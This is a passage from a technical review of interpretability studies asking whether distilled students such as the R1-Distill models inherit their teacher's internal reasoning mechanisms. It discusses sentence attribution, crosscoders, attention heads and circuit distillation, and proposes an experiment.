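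Comparing a student with its teacher is much easier when both models come from the same starting point. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) compares hidden states directly, using pairs of models with the same architecture, tokenizer and output layer. One pair is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a version of it with further reinforcement learning. R1 and its students don't meet these conditions. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) can compare models even when their widths differ. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) used it to compare the same 1.5B student with six possible teachers, some with wider layers, on identical text.

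An earlier checkpoint generated the 800,000 samples used to train both R1 and the students, so R1 is also not quite the students' teacher. A mechanism they share could have come from those samples, and a difference between them could come from R1's size, its base model or its last training stage.

Evidence that distillation adds a mechanism to a student doesn't show that R1 has the same mechanism. Baek and Tegmark found features by comparing distilled models with their base models, without examining R1. Venhoff and colleagues' results don't show that R1 shares the student's mechanisms either. Their hybrids, which steer the base model, recovered only about 11% of the accuracy gap for the R1-Distill models. The students may have gained something new that steering can't reproduce, but they could have developed it on their own to predict R1's words.

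A student and its teacher may resemble each other because they were pretrained on similar text, so a similarity found after distillation doesn't prove that distillation caused it. To show that it did, researchers have to compare the teacher with the student both before and after distillation. Ideally, they would also include a student trained on another teacher's traces.

### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the original student

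A distilled model might imitate its teacher on problems like those in training but revert to its original behavior on others. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* using three models trained by distillation alone: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a later R1 student, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and LIMO-v2, which was trained on only 800 examples. Each model answered each AIME problem 16 times and each graduate-level science question 8 times. The researchers then split the answers into sentences and calculated each sentence's probability under the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation, given the same preceding text.

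The probability of a sentence is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities:

p = exp(average of log pₖ)

If a sentence has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, then p is about 0.65. This averaging keeps long sentences from scoring lower just because they are long, and allows comparisons between models that tokenize text differently.

Liu and colleagues classify the sentences with two thresholds. A sentence is "shared" if all three probabilities are within α of one another. Otherwise, it is a "teacher" sentence if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than β, and a "student" sentence if the reverse is true. The remaining sentences are "boosted": teacher and original student roughly agree, but the distilled model gives a different probability, usually a higher one. Here are some invented examples with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1:

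| Teacher | Original student | Distilled model | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Shared |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.75 | Teacher |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Student |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Boosted |

Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning of traces, which often contains analysis of the question and a plan for the solution. In both R1 students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. In LIMO-v2, however, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct answers.

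The distilled models clearly kept writing in ways their teachers favoured, even on problems the students hadn't trained on. This shows shared behaviour but not necessarily shared mechanisms, because two models can give a sentence the same probability while computing it differently. The original student may also have been able to write some of the "teacher" sentences. R1 might give a sentence a higher probability simply because it is better at mathematics, and a strong model that had never taught the student might do the same. Including such a model in the comparison would show how many of the sentences can be attributed to R1 specifically.

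The boosted class is even harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues regard these sentences as habits of the original student that distillation strengthened. But every sentence was sampled from the distilled model, and sampling favours sentences to which that model happens to give a high probability. Some would therefore look boosted even if distillation had strengthened no particular habit.

The link between agreement and correct answers may partly reflect problem difficulty. Easy problems produce more correct answers, and R1 may also agree more with its students on easy problems. Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty.

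A training experiment provides somewhat better evidence. For each question, Liu and colleagues chose the teacher's response with the most teacher sentences, then trained students on those responses. Across four combinations of teacher and student, average accuracy on mathematics was 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen responses. With R1 as teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as student, it rose from 56.2% to 58.7%. Students may therefore learn more from text that is less like their own. But responses with more teacher sentences are also likely to be longer, which could explain some of the gain.

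### Effort on easy and hard problems

If a student had learned R1's way of determining when to stop reasoning, it should use many tokens on roughly the same problems as R1. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on arithmetic, logic and everyday causal reasoning problems with available human response times. It compared 14 models: R1, the chat model DeepSeek-V3, the six R1-Distill models and six instruction-tuned models from the same families.

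The researchers measured the correlation between the log of a model's token count and the log of human response time. They also compared the models' token counts with R1's, after standardising the counts within each task so that only differences between problems of the same type mattered.

| Model | Reasoning training | Correlation with human times | Correlation with R1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
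| R1 | Both | 0.64 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat model | 0.56 | – |
| Instruction-tuned models (average) | Chat models | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| R1-Distill models (average) | Distillation only | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The R1-Distill models wrote long traces like R1's, but their trace length didn't vary across problems the way R1's did. Hu and colleagues conclude that students copy the form of R1's reasoning without its function, and that only reinforcement learning produces humanlike effort.

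The second part of that conclusion is too strong. R1 had supervised fine-tuning on the same samples as the students, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation. DeepSeek-V3, which is about the same size as R1 but is not a reasoning model, came much closer to R1 than the students did, so size could explain much of the difference. Except for the 70B Llama model, the instruction-tuned models are also not the students' starting points, so their higher scores don't establish that distillation destroyed something the students once had.

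Hu and colleagues also describe a "linear inflation law", according to which distillation multiplies the length of a model's answers by about 2.44, whatever the difficulty of the problem. They obtained this number by comparing the average number of tokens per correct answer in each student and its instruction-tuned counterpart. It can't be true of individual problems, given their other results. Multiplying every token count by the same factor only adds a constant to its logarithm:

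log(2.44 · C) = log 2.44 + log C

If distillation had lengthened every answer by the same amount, the students' correlation would still have been 0.53 instead of 0.34, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. Distillation must therefore have lengthened answers to some problems much more than others.

The correlation could be lower even if the students share their teacher's mechanism. Hu and colleagues generated one answer per problem, and if chance detours strongly affect the length of a distilled model's traces, a single trace is a poor measure of their usual length. Weaker models also find different problems hard. If R1 and a 1.5B student both stopped as soon as they were confident, the student would still write more on the problems that are hard for it in particular.

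Even so, the result fits one internal finding. Cheng and colleagues found that confidence was unrelated to stopping in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but related to it in two models that had both kinds of training. If the students have learned R1's habit of rechecking but not to stop when they are confident, their trace lengths would follow difficulty less closely.

### Similar attention and similar features

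Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, measured which sentences of a trace attract attention in a teacher and a student. Some attention heads repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, such as those that state a plan or express doubt. The researchers identified these heads separately in each model, gave both models the same 128 mathematics traces, and ranked the sentences by the attention they received from later sentences.

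The rank correlation between the student's and teacher's sentence importance was 0.70 before the student trained on the teacher's traces and 0.78 afterward. Hartman and colleagues take this as a sign that the student inherited the teacher's weighting of sentences. But most of the agreement existed before distillation, perhaps because plans and corrections help any model predict what follows. Training on any similar text might have produced the increase, but the study didn't include a student trained on another teacher's traces to test this.

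The "teacher" was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a distilled model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether mechanisms pass from a model trained by reinforcement learning to its student. The measure also covers only where the heads attend, and two heads can attend to the same sentence but extract different information from it.

Yu and colleagues compared features instead, using their crosscoders to measure each model's share of a feature. In two of their runs with on-policy distillation, the students did not acquire the features that belonged mainly to their teachers, of which there were 42 in one run and 30 in the other. The students' average share of these features was 0.19 both before and after training, and no feature's share changed by more than 0.015.

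Students did change how often they used the features they already shared with their teachers. In the third run, the teacher was a version of the student with further reinforcement learning. The student used its "Wait" feature less often after training, almost exactly matching the teacher's rate. It used its feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" more often, moving most of the way to the teacher's rate.

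Their experiment with ordinary distillation, from a 4B teacher trained by reinforcement learning, gave a similar result. The student improved without acquiring the features strongly specific to the teacher, which numbered 24 before the fine-tuning and 25 after.

These are the closest comparisons of a reasoning teacher and its student at the level of features. They suggest that a student can adopt its teacher's behavior by using shared features differently. But all the teachers were closely related to their students and had few features of their own to pass on, so the result may not apply to R1 and a small Llama model. The researchers also intervened only in the students, and a feature present in both models can have a different effect in each.

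### Training a student to copy components

A few researchers have tried to transfer a mechanism deliberately, which requires measuring how much of it an ordinary student acquires anyway. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) used Llama 3 models, with 8B-parameter teachers and 1B and 3B students. The models didn't write reasoning traces. In the main task, they read which object was in which box and then named the contents of one box. Earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible for this, including some that fetch the object from the text.

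Wadhwa and colleagues paired each relevant student head with a teacher head and trained the student with the loss

L = L_task + λ · Σ (1 − CKA)

L_task rewards the student for giving the same answers as the teacher, the sum runs over the paired heads, and λ sets how heavily matching those heads is weighted. They then examined the 1B student on new prompts. "Causal agreement" in the table is the rank correlation between the importance of the student's heads and the importance of the teacher heads paired with them, where importance is measured by intervening on the heads.

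| 1B student | Similarity of paired heads (CKA) | Attention to the correct object | Causal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Trained on answers only | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Trained on answers and paired heads | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Training on answers alone made the student more accurate but barely increased its internal resemblance to the teacher. The matched student's rise in CKA to 0.71 is unsurprising because its training directly rewarded it. The attention and causal measures weren't in the loss, so they are better evidence that the matched student came to work more like its teacher.

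The pairing of heads is questionable, however. Wadhwa and colleagues define a student head's importance as the student's normal accuracy minus its accuracy without the head. For a teacher head, they subtract the teacher's accuracy without the head from the *student's* normal accuracy. When they compare the two, the student's normal accuracy cancels:

|(P_S − P_S without head) − (P_S − P_T without head)| = |P_T without head − P_S without head|

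The method therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with the same accuracy. The 1B student normally scores 68% and the teacher 85%. If removing a student head lowers the student's score by three points, to 65%, the ideal match is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's score by 20 points, also to 65%. Those two heads may well have different functions. The low similarity after training on answers could mean that the student's heads don't resemble the teacher's, or that the researchers compared the wrong heads. The pairs weren't arbitrary, though, because pairing the heads at random made the student less accurate than training on answers alone.

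Ordinary distillation from R1 also gives the student much more information than a single answer would. A trace includes the intermediate steps, so a student that computed them differently would still have to match the teacher at thousands of tokens. This probably makes their computation more similar, at least at the level of written steps, but how the student computes each step is still unknown.

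*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) did use reasoning traces. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, had itself learned to reason from larger models. It read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a long list. Saha Roy located the tokens at which the teacher decides between one code and a similar one, and the attention heads that carry this decision. One head put a third of its attention on earlier mentions of the similar code, and blocking that attention removed the head's effect.

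Saha Roy then trained some students on the teacher's traces in the ordinary way. Others also learned to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher at the decision tokens. The main test took the 40 most influential heads in each student and copied their outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the student would normally prefer a different code:

recovery = (preference with the 40 heads copied − preference with none) / (preference with all heads copied − preference with none)

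If the student's preference for the original code is −2 with no heads copied, +4 with the 40 heads copied and +6 with all heads copied, recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

| Student | Before training | Traces only | Traces and attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

In SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, imitating traces did little to concentrate the decision in a few heads, while supervising attention did a great deal. Qwen3-4B comes from the teacher's own family and already had most of the effect. (The table is for training with 16-bit weights. With a 32-bit copy to accumulate small updates, traces alone brought the two students to 0.53 and 0.86.)

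The recovery test measures how much of the decision a few of the student's own heads carry, so high recovery doesn't mean that the student uses the teacher's method. The two kinds of student didn't differ on three measures closer to the method: how strongly the heads attend to the relevant part of the code list, whether they look back at the similar code, and how early the choice becomes fixed. Saha Roy explicitly doesn't claim to have copied the teacher's algorithm.

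The two kinds of student also showed no detectable difference in coding performance on the test. Students can evidently perform alike despite large internal differences, so R1's students may match its answers without sharing its mechanisms. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) likewise notes that distilled models often develop alternative strategies to approximate a larger teacher.

Training on a teacher's text can still change a student's internals to resemble the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) added a steering vector for a trait to a teacher, had it generate text, and trained a student on that text. The student's activations shifted in the same direction as the steered teacher's, even when its behaviour did not show the trait. The experiment wasn't about reasoning, and the directions of the two shifts can be compared only if the models have the same activation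 space. The result suggests that a student is most likely to inherit a teacher's internal directions when both come from the same base model, which is not the case for R1 and its students.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to find features that R1 and a student share, then alter them in both models. Crosscoders can already compare models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained them on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct paired with Qwen3-8B, and on GPT-OSS-20B paired with R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They first matched stretches of text with the same content, because the models divide text into tokens differently, and this gave 100 million pairs of activations. R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a student of R1, but it was paired with an OpenAI model, not with its teacher.

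Jiralerspong and Bricken also showed how to translate a steering vector from model A to model B. They find the shared features whose directions in A are most similar to the vector, and average the same features' directions in B:

v_B = Σ wᵢ dᵢᴮ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = cos(v_A, dᵢᴬ)

Suppose a backtracking vector in R1 has a similarity of 0.6 with a feature for doubt and 0.2 with one for arithmetic. The translated vector then combines the student's directions for doubt and arithmetic, with three times as much weight on doubt. In a test, a vector that made Llama flatter the user had much the same effect on Qwen after translation.

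For R1, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Give R1, a student and the student's starting model the same traces, and train a crosscoder on all three.
2. Look for features that become active when a trace contains a planted error, and check whether the student shares them with R1 more strongly than its starting model does.
3. Remove each feature from R1 and from the student, and count how many of the planted errors each model still corrects.
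4. Repeat the removal with random features of the same strength, and translate R1's backtracking vector to find out whether it works in the student.

If both models stopped correcting the same kinds of error, that would be good evidence that they share a computation. If only R1 stopped, the student would have to be correcting errors through a different computation. If both wrote "Wait" less often but corrected as many errors as before, they would share only a feature that affects wording.

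The interventions are essential because a feature's presence in a crosscoder is not evidence that it affects the model's behavior. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo used a crosscoder to compare Qwen3-4B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. They found features specific to the trained version, which reappeared when they repeated the procedure with other random seeds. But removing these features affected mathematical performance no more specifically than removing random features of the same size.

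Comparing students with their teachers also poses technical problems. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that the standard crosscoder training objective overestimates how much two models share when their activations differ substantially, as they do between mixture-of-experts and dense models. Interventions may also be hard to match, because R1 responded to steering only after its usual opening words and sometimes returned to normal under stronger steering.

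Nobody appears to have published this experiment for R1 and one of its students. Goodfire trained dictionaries on R1 alone, and Yu and colleagues worked with much smaller teachers. Newer methods such as *OPMD* (2026) aim to transfer a mechanism by training a student to reproduce the effects of a teacher's intermediate states, but they don't test whether training on ordinary traces already transfers it.

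A smaller version of this experiment would take much less compute. Lee and colleagues' CountDown model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, and it relies on three known attention heads to recognise a correct solution. Researchers could train a fresh copy of its base model on its traces. Teacher and student would then share an architecture and starting weights, so researchers could switch off the same three heads in both. The base model depends on these heads only weakly. If the student came to depend on them as strongly as the teacher does, the traces alone would have been enough to reproduce that part of the mechanism. Repeating the test with a Llama student, whose heads do not correspond to the teacher's, would show whether the student must share the teacher's base model.
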